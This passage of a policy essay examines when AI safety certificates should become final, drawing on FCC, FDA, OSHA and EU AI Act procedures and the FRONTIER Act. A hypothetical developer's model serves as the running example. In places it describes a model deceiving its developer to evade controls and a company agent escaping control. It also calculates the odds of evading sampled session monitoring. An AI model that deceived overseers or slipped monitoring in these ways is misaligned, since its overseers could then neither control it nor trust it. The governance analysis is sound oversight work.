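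If Ostrander's finding had the same status, the biologist's shares in Larkfield might be a reason to reopen it. The economist who showed that Larkfield had counted the same benefits twice would not be able to get it reopened, even though her objection bears directly on whether the finding is right.

Uncorrected mistakes are tolerable in arbitration because both sides present their case to the arbitrator and the award mostly binds only them. But nobody argued against Larkfield while Ostrander examined Wren, and people like Calder suffer much of the harm from a mistake. It therefore makes sense for a certificate to become final on signature only if it has little effect on outsiders. An auditor's report under the White House accord could be final between Larkfield and the auditor without doing much harm, since no court or regulator has to accept it.

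### The thirty days after a radio approval

A company that wants to sell a phone or Wi-Fi router in the United States generally needs a certification that the device meets the Federal Communications Commission's technical limits. The Commission delegates certification to private firms called telecommunication certification bodies. The manufacturer sends one of them an application with test results from a recognised laboratory, and the certifier must accept those results and not repeat tests unnecessarily. If the application meets the requirements, the certifier grants the certification and the manufacturer can start selling the device.

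The grant is still provisional at that point. Under 47 CFR 2.962, either the Commission or the certifier that issued the grant may set it aside within 30 days if it doesn't comply with the requirements, or if the applicant asks. In *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (Federal Register, 2015), the Commission chose the term "set aside" for a certifier's decision to take back its own grant. A certifier has no power over its competitors' grants. That limit would matter in AI too, because a rival assessor that could cancel Ostrander's findings might do so to win Larkfield's business.

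After the thirtieth day the certifier loses this power. It must still test samples of products it has certified and, if a router fails, tell the manufacturer and the Commission. But only the Commission can now cancel the certification against the manufacturer's wishes, and it generally has to follow the procedure for taking away a radio station's licence, which gives the holder notice and a chance to be heard. The router's approval is in force both before and after this change, which affects only who can cancel it and how much they must prove.

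The FCC proposed new safeguards for certifiers in 2024, in *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies*, and has been revising its rules on them since, so anyone relying on the 30 days should check the current rule.

A 30-day deadline suits radios because many mistakes show up in the application file. An engineer at the Commission can see from the file that the laboratory tested the wrong frequency band or that the certifier overlooked a missing report. A router sold in the second month should also have the same circuitry as the one the laboratory tested. Wren's faults are harder to find on paper. The university laboratory that drew out a dangerous capability needed six weeks with the model, so it would have missed a 30-day deadline even if it had started on the day Ostrander signed.

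### Conditional on later tests

When an assessor knows exactly what it hasn't been able to check, the certificate can take effect at once but be conditional on a later test. American drug law has used this method since 1992. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious illness on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, and require the manufacturer to run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit.

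The FDA approved Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, on this basis in 2011. In 2019, results from the confirmatory trial showed that it didn't work. The agency proposed to withdraw approval in 2020, but the manufacturer fought the proposal, and the approval ended only in April 2023. The drug stayed on the market for about four years after the results because the failed trial didn't itself end the approval and only gave the agency a reason to begin proceedings. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a faster withdrawal procedure and the power to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

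It would be better for a condition on an AI certificate to state what happens if it isn't met. On 22 June Ostrander accepted Larkfield's promise to monitor its own engineers' agents. If the certificate had been conditional, Ostrander could have required Larkfield to show by 15 July that the monitoring was running. Otherwise, the certificate would have lapsed on 16 July without anyone having to bring a case. Larkfield might still have let the agent run freely in August, but it couldn't have called Wren certified at the time.

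This design works only for gaps that somebody can name in advance. A condition about monitoring will not expose a biological capability that nobody suspected. The developer will also press for tests it expects to pass, and the assessor has some reason to agree because the developer pays it.

### Fixed terms in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 44* sets out how long a notified body's certificate can last under the AI Act. The maximum is five years for AI systems covered by Annex I, which lists product-safety laws such as those on medical devices and machinery, and four years for systems covered by Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as biometrics. The notified body can choose a shorter term. It can also extend a certificate any number of times at the provider's request, but each extension requires a re-assessment and has the same maximum length, according to Mishcon de Reya's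 *Article 44 Certificates*.

When a certificate expires, the provider has to show that its system still meets the requirements. If a regulator wants to cancel a certificate early, it has to find evidence and defend its decision. Expiry therefore gives an authority with few staff a safeguard that takes little work.

But AI can change a lot in four years. A certificate signed in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, would be expiring only now. The Act partly deals with this by requiring a new assessment when the provider substantially modifies the system, even if the certificate hasn't expired. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned in advance and described at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The rule also doesn't require a new assessment when the system stays the same but attackers learn new ways to fool it.

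A certificate with a fixed term isn't final during that term, because the notified body can suspend or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements. A hospital that buys a diagnostic device with a five-year certificate therefore knows the latest date the certificate can end, but can't count on it remaining valid until then.

### Continuous assessment

The FRONTIER Act does not provide for a lasting certificate. Under the July text in the U.S. House, Ostrander would decide how often to report based on how severe Larkfield's risks are and how fast they are changing, but it would have to report at least every six months. Ostrander's seven-day duty to report that an earlier finding is no longer valid would also apply if it determined that its recommended corrective actions would no longer be adequate, or that a statement in Larkfield's post-assessment report had become inaccurate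 or misleading. The regulator could order an extra assessment at any time to check whether the findings can be reproduced, even if nothing had gone wrong.

No finding under this bill ever becomes final. Larkfield can release Wren without a favourable finding, so finality matters less to it than to a developer in a place where a certificate brings a legal benefit, as it would in Ohio.

The bill also has gaps, including that it sets no date on which an old finding lapses. If Ostrander missed its 1 December deadline, it could lose its licence, but the daily fines for developers don't cover an assessor's late report. Larkfield could go on citing the June finding and selling Wren. The seven days run from Ostrander's determination, so an assessor can delay its determination without being late. A better rule would start the seven days when the assessor receives information that a competent assessor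 would investigate.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a solution to the first gap. It warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks", because developers adjust models and the surrounding software, and users change their behaviour. It therefore recommends that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically if an important assumption fails. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, review major changes and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily, such as how a model responds to outside software.

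If Ostrander had written in June that its finding depended on Larkfield monitoring its engineers' agents by 1 July, the finding would have lapsed when Larkfield missed that date. But only Larkfield would have known, unless the monitoring system sent its logs to Ostrander or Larkfield had to report a missed date. Otherwise, the public would have gone on reading a certificate that had already ended.

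The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company provides and examines the whole organisation, rather than mainly a particular system. The paper describes level 1 as the best of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2, which requires more access to non-public information, is its near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At level 4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January 2026.

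These levels should affect when a certificate becomes final. A level 1 finding depends heavily on the company's own account, so later facts are more likely to overturn it, and there's a good case for keeping the certificate provisional for longer. But even a level 4 finding would go out of date, because an auditor that ruled out deception in June would not have examined a feature that Larkfield added in July.

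Many of the paper's contributors work at organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Fathom, which test AI systems or want to build up the auditing profession. They may well be right that continuous assessment is safer, but it would also create a lot of paid work for auditors.

### Permission by default

A developer can also receive permission because nobody acted in time. Under the American AI Security Act, Gottheimer and Lawler's bill for government review before release, a developer would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk reported that the agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help somebody make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30 days, according to New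 Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

If Larkfield submitted Wren 4 on 1 March, the review would end on 31 March, or on 30 April with the extension. If the agency hadn't finished by then, Larkfield could release Wren 4 anyway.

The deadline protects developers from an agency that blocks a product by doing nothing. Without it, a short-staffed NSA or an official who wanted to favour a competitor could hold up Wren 4 indefinitely, and Larkfield would have no decision to appeal against.

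If the agency missed a deadline, a model could go through before anyone had finished examining it. The workload could be heavy, because developers would also have to resubmit a model after a substantial modification. If six companies each made one such modification a month, the agency would have 72 reviews a year and about six open at any time, not counting extensions. The hardest cases would be the most likely to run out of time. Developers would also have a reason to send in huge files and answer questions slowly, unless the deadline were paused while the agency waited for information.

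According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. If he's right, a missed deadline would leave the public relying on outside assessments that are inadequate on their own.

Permission by default should therefore never be final, and it shouldn't count as evidence that a model is safe. Under American merger law, for example, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. They can go ahead if the government doesn't act to stop them, but the statute allows the government to challenge the merger later. The Federal Trade Commission let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and sued over the purchase in 2020. It lost at trial in 2025 because it hadn't proved that the company still held a monopoly, not because it had let the deal through.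 A developer that released a model after the NSA missed its deadline should describe the model as unreviewed.

### The case for finality and the case against

A hospital chain might spend a year building its patient-triage software on Wren. If the Office could cancel Wren's certificate the following spring merely because a new official read the June report differently, the chain would have to plan for that risk or choose a model whose seller had never sought a certificate. Larkfield's investors would face a similar problem. A certificate that anyone can reopen at any time gives a developer little in return for the cost of getting it, which matters most under voluntary schemes like California's.

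Finality also limits political pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would oversee assessors. If that official could cancel certificates freely, the government could threaten to cancel Larkfield's after its chief executive criticised the president. Once the certificate is final, the official has to name a legal ground for cancelling it and prove that the ground applies. However, finality would also preserve a certificate that an assessor granted under pressure from an administration friendly to the developer.

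One argument against finality is that models change often. A defender of finality can fairly answer that Ostrander certified Wren 3.2, so its finding doesn't apply to a modified model. But that makes the certificate less valuable to the hospital chain, because if Larkfield modifies Wren every month, the chain has a final certificate for a model it no longer uses.

Improvements in testing are harder to deal with. Suppose Wren 3.2 has not changed, but in October a researcher publishes a new way to draw out hidden capabilities, and Wren then completes 120 of the 200 simulated intrusions instead of 31. Ostrander did competent work in June with the methods it had, but its conclusion would still be wrong. A rule that allowed reopening only for fraud or bias would leave that conclusion in place.

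Lawmakers could let the deadline depend on the kind of objection. They could make the assessor's judgement calls final quite soon, so that nobody could reopen the certificate a year later just to argue that 31 intrusions were too many. They could still allow the certificate to be challenged at any time with evidence that the developer hid something, or that the model is materially more dangerous than the assessor believed. Hospitals and investors would then be protected from officials who had merely changed their minds, but would still bear the risk that Wren turned out to be dangerous. They should bear some of that risk, because otherwise people like Calder would bear all of it.

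### How long should a challenge period last?

Nobody has good figures for how long hidden defects in certified frontier models take to come to light, so this calculation is only illustrative. Suppose every defect is present when the assessor signs, each undiscovered defect has the same chance of being found every day, and finding one takes 60 days on average. The share found within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/60). About 39% of the defects would be found within a 30-day challenge period, and about 78% within a 90-day period.

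Each further 30 days catches 39% of what remains, so the second month adds about 24 percentage points and the third about 14. Catching 95% would take roughly 180 days, and by then the FRONTIER Act would require a new report anyway.

The results depend heavily on the 60-day average:

| Average time to find a defect | Found in 30 days | Found in 90 days | Found in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 78% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
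| 60 days | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 180 days | 15% | 39% | 63% |

If defects in AI models usually take six months to find, even a 90-day period would miss most of them.

The constant rate is also unrealistic, because some defects are much easier to find than others. Suppose that half take 10 days to find on average and half take 110. The overall average is still 60 days, but a 30-day period now catches 59% of defects instead of 39%. A 90-day period catches 78%, as before, and a 180-day period catches only 90%. A short period therefore catches more defects than the simple model predicts, but those it misses are mostly the ones that are hard to find, which may also be the most serious.

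The model leaves out defects that nobody ever finds, defects that criminals find and keep secret, and defects that Larkfield introduces after the certificate takes effect. It gives a small flaw the same weight as a route to a biological weapon. It also assumes that the same number of people are looking every day, with the same access, but Larkfield could slow the search by restricting who can test Wren.

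If a defect comes to light after the period closes, the Office could still try to withdraw the certificate on the limited grounds that remain. The harm from missing the deadline therefore depends on how hard those grounds are to prove. A 30-day period may be tolerable if withdrawal is quick when the evidence is strong, but even 90 days seems short if withdrawal follows the evidence by about four years, as it did with Makena.

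Finally, the calculation assumes that people can start looking on the day the assessor signs. Ostrander signed on 1 June, but the FRONTIER Act would give Larkfield until 1 July to publish the report. A 30-day period that ran from the signature would close that same day, so outsiders could lose their chance to object before they had read the report.

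## Public notice and the right to object

A challenge period helps only people who hear about the certificate in time and know where to send an objection. Lawmakers who want outsiders to have a real chance to object must decide what to publish and when, who may object, what objectors must show, and who must answer them.

Publication could mean one line on the Office's website or the whole report with its test data. If the Office announced only that Ostrander had made a favourable finding on 1 June, readers might doubt Ostrander but couldn't say what was wrong with the finding. They would need the report to learn that Ostrander had the unrestricted model for only nine days.

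Public notice can come before or after a certificate takes effect. Notice beforehand delays every developer, including those whose certificates nobody disputes. If notice comes afterwards, customers may have signed contracts by the time the first objection arrives, and the regulator will be more reluctant to disrupt those contracts.

A law can let anyone object, or only people with a stake in the outcome, or only public officials. A stake is hard to define in advance. In June, Ines Calder was a warehouse worker with no connection to Larkfield, so a stake requirement would have barred her from objecting until the valve opened.

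The law must also set how much an objector has to show. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and people in the field agree little about the key risks. A competent outsider may therefore spot a real mistake, but two competent people may also disagree when neither has made one. If objectors had to prove the finding wrong, almost nobody with only a redacted report could succeed. If any disagreement were enough, the regulator would have to repeat the assessment for every critic. A sensible threshold is a specific, checkable error or omission that could change the finding. The economist who showed that Larkfield had counted the same benefits twice would probably meet it, but somebody who merely thinks that 31 successful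 intrusions are too many would not.

Finally, someone has to answer the objections. Ostrander knows the work best, but would be defending itself. The Office is more independent, though it would need staff who can follow a technical argument. American agencies generally have to respond to significant public comments when they make a rule, and a court can strike down the rule if they don't. Without a comparable duty, the Office could file every objection and do nothing about it.

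### What the FRONTIER Act would publish

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Office receives Ostrander's report as soon as Larkfield does, so Larkfield can't negotiate over the final report before the Office has seen it. The bill doesn't forbid Ostrander from showing Larkfield a draft, however. The public may have to wait 30 days for a summary and a redacted copy.

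The duty to publish covers only the 1 June report. Nobody has to publish Larkfield's reply of 15 June, or the post-assessment report that gives Ostrander's opinion of 22 June to the Office. On 1 July the public could read that Ostrander wanted closer monitoring of the engineers' agents, but not that Larkfield had only promised it. A reader might well assume that Larkfield had fixed the problem. Publishing the reply and the opinion would have taken very little effort and would have let somebody ask in July whether the monitoring had started. The bill also doesn't require publication of a supplemental report that withdraws an earlier finding.

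Larkfield decides what to black out, but only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal privacy. The public version must describe and justify each redaction. The Under Secretary who runs the Office, the US Attorney General, and any state attorney general who has opted in to receive reports can challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide and may read the full report in private.

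A journalist or a university can't start this review. They could ask a state attorney general to do it, but the state may know no more than they do. Opted-in states receive the redacted report under one clause, and it's unclear whether another clause entitles them to the full one. The bill also sets no deadline for publishing a corrected version. If a state complained on 10 July, the Under Secretary could take until 9 August to rule, and readers would have to wait longer for the missing passage.

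The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, wouldn't help, because the FRONTIER Act exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that the government receives under the Act's assessment provisions. This exemption is broader than the ordinary one for trade secrets, under which an agency still has to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the secret part. It would let the Office withhold even the pages that contain no trade secrets.

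### How outsiders could reach the regulator

The bill gives the public one formal channel, a confidential system for reporting critical safety incidents. These incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls.

Calder could report the gas leak on the ground that Larkfield had lost control of its agent. She would have to explain why the leak counts as a critical safety incident and state whether it involved Larkfield's internal use of a model, which a warehouse worker is unlikely to know. The Under Secretary must review every incident report from a developer but only "may review" one from the public. The bill doesn't require a reply, and the annual report that the Under Secretary would send Congress and the President from 2028 would cover the incidents reviewed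 only in anonymous and aggregated form, so Calder might never find out whether anyone had read her report.

Most objections to a certificate don't fit this channel, because they don't concern an incident. The university laboratory that drew a dangerous capability out of Wren has found a hazard that hasn't yet hurt anyone, and the economist has found an accounting error. Both could write to the Office anyway, and the Office could order an extra assessment to check Ostrander's findings. But the bill doesn't give either of them a period in which to object or a right to an answer.

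They could not sue Ostrander either. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over catastrophic harm from models it assessed, unless a plaintiff proves by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused a death or serious physical injury. Calder might try to prove this, but the economist has no injury to sue over.

The public would have more say before any assessment began, because the Under Secretary would have to issue the bill's regulations, including the minimum requirements for assessments, through the usual notice and public comment. The economist could argue then for a rule on how developers count benefits, though she couldn't yet see how Larkfield would count its own.

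No later text has changed any of this. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the introduced version as the latest in September, when the bill was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarised, Trahan's revision would expand incident reporting and add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help to build new models. Neither change would let outsiders object to a finding, and wider incident reporting would help Calder more than the economist. Trahan could still add a right to object, because the full text was not yet public on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast also reported that Representative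 Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure.

### Objecting to the assessor

Two older procedures allow objections at a different point, when the government is deciding whether to trust an assessor.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, requires employers to use certified versions of many kinds of equipment. It recognises private laboratories, such as UL, to test products and put their marks on them. Under Appendix A to 29 CFR 1910.7, a laboratory applies for recognition, OSHA's staff review the application and usually visit, and the head of the agency makes a preliminary finding. OSHA publishes notice of the finding in the *Federal Register* and gives the public at least 30 days to comment, or 15 if a recognised laboratory wants to renew or widen its recognition.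 Anyone can read the application and the staff's recommendation. If a comment raises a serious objection, the head of OSHA can order a special review before making the final decision, which OSHA also publishes.

According to many of OSHA's final notices on testing laboratories, nobody commented. The laboratories may have been good, or few people may read such notices in the *Federal Register*.

After OSHA recognises UL, it doesn't ask for comments on each product UL certifies. Someone who thinks UL has certified a dangerous power tool can complain to UL, because OSHA requires every recognised laboratory to have a fair and reasonable system for handling complaints and disputes.

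Under Article 30 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission and member states can object to the designation of a notified body, but the public cannot. A member state that wants to designate a body must tell the Commission and the other member states what the body will assess and why it is competent. They then have two weeks to object if the body has an accreditation certificate, or two months if the state relies on other evidence of competence. If any of them objects in that time, the body can't start work as a notified body, and the Commission consults the states involved and the body before deciding whether the designation is justified.

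Other member states have good reason to examine a proposed designation, because a certificate from a notified body in one state is valid in all of them. If Ireland designated a European branch of Ostrander, a hospital in Munich might soon buy devices that Ostrander had certified. Germany could object that Ostrander earned most of its income from one developer, and the branch would then have to wait for the Commission's decision.

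| Choice | OSHA laboratory | EU notified body | FRONTIER Act finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can read | The preliminary finding, the application and the staff's recommendation | Details for the Commission and member states | A summary and the redacted report |
| When | Before recognition | Before the body starts work | Up to 30 days after the developer receives the report |
| Who may object | Anyone | The Commission and other member states | Nobody, though officials may dispute redactions |
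| What an objection must show | A serious reason to doubt the preliminary finding | No stated threshold | No provision |
| Who answers | The head of OSHA | The Commission | No provision |

Both working procedures allow objections to an assessor's appointment but not to individual certificates. This makes sense for power tools, because laboratories certify far too many products for OSHA to invite comments on each one. That reason is much weaker for frontier models. If eight companies met the FRONTIER Act's threshold for very large developers, their assessors would file about sixteen regular reports a year. An Office that can do the rest of its job should be able to handle objections to that many reports.

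An objection to the appointment also comes too early to catch most mistakes. When the Office licensed Ostrander, an objector could have pointed out that Ostrander's partners used to work for Larkfield, but could not have known that Ostrander would later ask for thirty days with Wren and accept nine.

A comment period on assessors' licences would be worth having, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't provide one. The bill would have expert panels advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. The Under Secretary might be able to add a comment period by regulation, since the bill allows any other rules reasonably necessary to run the licensing system.

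In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose relying even more on how auditors are appointed. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, and an opt-in fee on the industry would help pay for the system. Larkfield could no longer pick Ostrander, so outsiders would have less reason to suspect the choice. But a neutrally assigned auditor can still count benefits twice, and the economist wouldn't learn from the proposal's main safeguards where to send her objection.

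### Complaints and alerts in the EU

Nobody certifies general-purpose models under the AI Act, so outsiders in Europe have no certificate to challenge. They can instead tell the Commission's AI Office that a developer has broken the law or that its model is dangerous.

Article 89 gives downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, the right to complain to the AI Office. The maker of a diagnostic device that runs on Wren is one example. Its complaint has to identify Larkfield's point of contact, describe the facts, name the provisions it believes Larkfield has broken and explain why it believes so. The company can include its own evidence but doesn't have to prove the violation, which would be hard to do because it sees only what Larkfield shows its customers. Article 89 sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond.

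A downstream provider is a good source of evidence because it knows how the model behaves in daily use. But it also depends on the developer. A small company whose only product runs on Wren may keep quiet for fear that Larkfield will charge it more or cut off its access.

Somebody in Calder's position couldn't use Article 89. She could complain to a national market surveillance authority under Article 85, which is open to anyone with grounds to think somebody has violated the Act. The authority would have to take her complaint into account, but the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The authority could ask the Commission to use its powers if it needed help with its own work.

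Article 90 of the EU AI Act allows a scientific panel of independent experts to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give facts and reasons. The Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model itself, but it doesn't have to do either. If the panel needs information from the developer for its work, it can ask the Commission to request it.

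The university laboratory would do best to take its discovery to a member of this panel. No one can force the panel to adopt it, but the Commission would find it hard to ignore an alert from its own advisers. The FRONTIER Act's expert panels have no comparable power, because they advise on assessors' licences, not on models.

### Outsiders can't test the model

The first objection to public challenge, that most challengers will be uninformed because they can't test the unrestricted model, applies only to some challenges. Somebody who claims that Ostrander missed a dangerous capability will usually have to find that capability, and the public version of Wren may refuse to show it. Other challenges don't require testing the model. The economist needs only Larkfield's figures, a former colleague could reveal that the subcontractor's biologist owns Larkfield shares, and anyone who reads that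 Larkfield should monitor its agents can ask whether it has started.

One remedy is to give approved researchers supervised access. The EU's Digital Services Act does something similar for the largest online platforms. Researchers who meet conditions on independence and data security can apply through a national regulator for the platforms' internal data. For AI, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. That promise would protect people who test the public version of Wren, but it wouldn't get the university into the locked room.

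Supervised access takes time and puts the model at some risk. Suppose ten teams each want six weeks with the unrestricted model, and Larkfield has two secure rooms. The work would take thirty weeks, but Ostrander's next report would be due after about twenty-six. Larkfield could open more rooms, but every extra team gives someone another chance to steal the model. The Office would also have to decide which teams to admit, and an official could use that power to keep out a laboratory that had embarrassed the government.

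A cheaper version would let the university describe the test it wants and have Ostrander run it. The university wouldn't see the weights, and Larkfield would need no extra rooms. But the university would have to trust the firm whose work it was challenging, and it couldn't adjust the test as results came in. Larkfield or the government could instead pay a different assessor to run the test.

### Details that help attackers

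Suppose Ostrander's report states that Larkfield checks one in every fifty sessions in which an engineer uses a Wren agent. If Larkfield publishes the figure and picks the sessions at random, a dishonest engineer who needs twenty sessions to steal something can work out that he has about a 67% chance of avoiding every check. But if Larkfield redacts the figure as a risk-prevention mechanism, outsiders can't object that one in fifty is too few.

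The usual remedy is to publish a redacted report and put the dangerous details in a confidential annex, which the FRONTIER Act allows. To preserve a right to object, the law could also let a few outsiders read the annex on strict terms. In American anti-dumping cases, for example, lawyers for domestic producers can read a foreign rival's confidential prices and costs under a protective order, but they may not show them to their clients.

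An objector would then have to pay for a lawyer or expert the Office was willing to admit, and couldn't discuss the most important evidence with that person. Each reader could also leak the evidence. The public would have to take the reader's word that one in fifty was enough, although that is better than relying only on Larkfield's and Ostrander's word.

The objector's evidence can be dangerous too. If the university published its method for drawing out Wren's hidden capability, criminals could immediately copy it. Security researchers deal with this problem by telling the software's maker first and publishing later. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw. The university could send its method to the Office and Larkfield in confidence and publish after a similar delay. During that delay, however, hospitals would keep relying on a certificate that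 the university and the Office had reason to doubt. The Office could announce that it had received a serious objection without giving details, but a baseless objection could then damage a developer's sales.

### Objections meant to cause delay

American drug regulation shows how competitors can exploit a right to object. Anyone can file a "citizen petition" asking the FDA to take or refuse an action, and makers of brand-name drugs have used these petitions to oppose the approval of cheaper generic versions. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that one company, ViroPharma, made 43 filings with the FDA to protect its antibiotic Vancocin from generic competition. A court dismissed the case in 2018 because the conduct had ended years before the Commission sued, so it never decided whether the filings were a sham.

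In 2007 Congress barred the FDA from delaying a generic drug's approval because of a petition unless delay is necessary to protect public health. It also set a deadline for the agency to answer, now 150 days, and let the agency reject petitions whose main purpose is delay and which raise no valid issue on their face. Petitioners must certify when they learned of the information they rely on and who is paying them. These rules didn't end the use of petitions to delay generics. Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti found that the FDA denied 92% of the petitions covered by the law between 2011 and 2015. Some of the denied petitions may have been filed in good faith, but the agency's staff had to answer them all.

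An AI law could copy these rules. The certificate would stay in force while the Office considered an objection, the objector would have to disclose its commercial interests, and the Office would have to answer by a fixed date. A competitor that wanted to spoil Wren's launch would then gain little by objecting.

These rules also have drawbacks. If the certificate stays in force, a sound objection doesn't protect anyone until the Office acts on it, so the Office would need the power to suspend the certificate quickly when the evidence is strong. Disclosure could deter a Larkfield employee who knows that the monitoring isn't running but fears losing her job, so the law should let her give her name to the Office alone. A filing fee would be a poor way to discourage bad objections, because a rival developer could easily pay $50,000, while a university laboratory might not be able to afford it.

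How much a competitor could gain by objecting depends on the certificate's legal effect. Larkfield can release Wren without a favourable finding under the FRONTIER Act, so an objection couldn't delay the launch. Under Ohio's bill, Larkfield could lose its protection from lawsuits if a pause made the certificate invalid, so a competitor would have much more reason to ask for a pause.

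## When a regulator may look behind a certificate

In July the economist writes to the Office and encloses the page on which Larkfield counted the same benefits twice. The Office could ask Ostrander to explain the calculation. It could reopen the matter by ordering a new examination of Larkfield's safeguards, while the June finding stays in force. Or it could override Ostrander by setting the finding aside or replacing it with its own.

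A law can require more of the Office at each step. Answering a question takes Ostrander an afternoon. A fresh examination takes weeks, and customers who hear about it may put off buying Wren. If the Office overrides the finding, Larkfield and the hospital chain lose something they have relied on, and if the Office is mistaken, it has also punished a developer whose safeguards were good enough.

### Easy to question, hard to override

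Suppose assessors sign 100 favourable findings, and 10 of them are wrong. An official at the Office reads every file and asks about anything odd. She suspects 8 of the 10 wrong findings, but also 18 of the 90 sound ones. If the Office overrode all 26, it would be mistaken in 18 cases, or about 69% of them.

Instead, the Office orders fresh examinations of the 26. These correctly identify 7 of the 8 wrong findings but mistakenly reject 1 of the 18 sound ones. If the Office overrides the eight findings rejected on re-examination, only one of those decisions is a mistake. The figures are invented, but the reasoning holds for any check that is cheap and unreliable. If the Office had needed strong evidence before asking its first question, it would have caught few of the ten wrong findings, because most of the evidence was in files it hadn't yet seen.

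American law already makes it easy for agencies to demand information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on suspicion that the law is being broken, "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not". Its demand must still be reasonably relevant and not too vague.

Officials can abuse a low threshold for asking questions. An official who dislikes Larkfield could send it new questions every week. The Office should have to record a reason for each request, even if nobody has to approve it. It should also keep routine questions confidential so that they don't frighten Wren's customers.

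The standard for overriding a finding should depend partly on how well the assessor worked. In *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), the Supreme Court said that the weight a court gives an agency's opinion should depend on, among other things, how thoroughly the agency considered the matter and how sound its reasoning was. A regulator could treat assessors' findings the same way. Ostrander spent more than three months on Larkfield's records and interviews, so its view of the company's governance would deserve more deference than its view of what Wren can do without its safeguards, which it formed in nine days.

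### What the American and European texts allow

| Regime | To ask questions | To reopen | To override |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | A request, with no reason given | The Under Secretary determines that a new assessment is necessary for a listed purpose | No provision |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A request that states its legal basis and purpose | The developer's information is insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risk | No certificate exists; the Commission reaches its own conclusion |
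| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A request for what the authority needs for its work | Sufficient reason to think that the system presents a risk | A finding that the system breaks the Act, or that it complies but still presents a risk |

Section 5(n) of the July U.S. House text requires Larkfield and Ostrander to give the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request. Those materials would include the results of the 200 simulated intrusions and Larkfield's benefit figures, but probably not anything Larkfield had kept from Ostrander. The clause doesn't mention access to Wren itself. A developer that refuses an ordered assessment faces fines of up to $1 million a day, but violating section 5(n) isn't on the list of finable violations. If Larkfield refused to hand over the files, the Attorney General would have to ask a court to order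 it to do so. An assessor that refused could lose its licence.

Section 5(h) deals with reopening by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", check on recommended corrective actions, or monitor significant changes in risk. Any one of these purposes is enough, without evidence that Ostrander made a mistake.

Reproducing a finding doesn't validate it. If Ostrander repeats its intrusion tests and Wren again completes about 31, the Office learns that the number is stable. But Ostrander would probably double-count the benefits again, because it would use the same figures in the same way. To validate the finding, somebody else should choose the tests and check the reasoning. Section 5(h) doesn't require a different firm. The Office may tell Larkfield to "obtain" an assessment, and Larkfield could obtain it from Ostrander unless the order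 or a regulation rules that out.

The bill has no rule for what happens if a second assessor disagrees with the first, and section 5 doesn't let the Under Secretary replace Ostrander's finding. The Office could press Ostrander to reconsider, take action against its licence, or refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A wrong finding that doesn't warrant an emergency order could stay on Larkfield's website until Ostrander corrects it or the next report replaces it. The Under Secretary must write regulations on when corrective action is mandatory, and these might narrow the gap.

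Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to test a general-purpose model itself when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the office wants to investigate systemic risk. It must first consult the board of member-state representatives. The Commission can then demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

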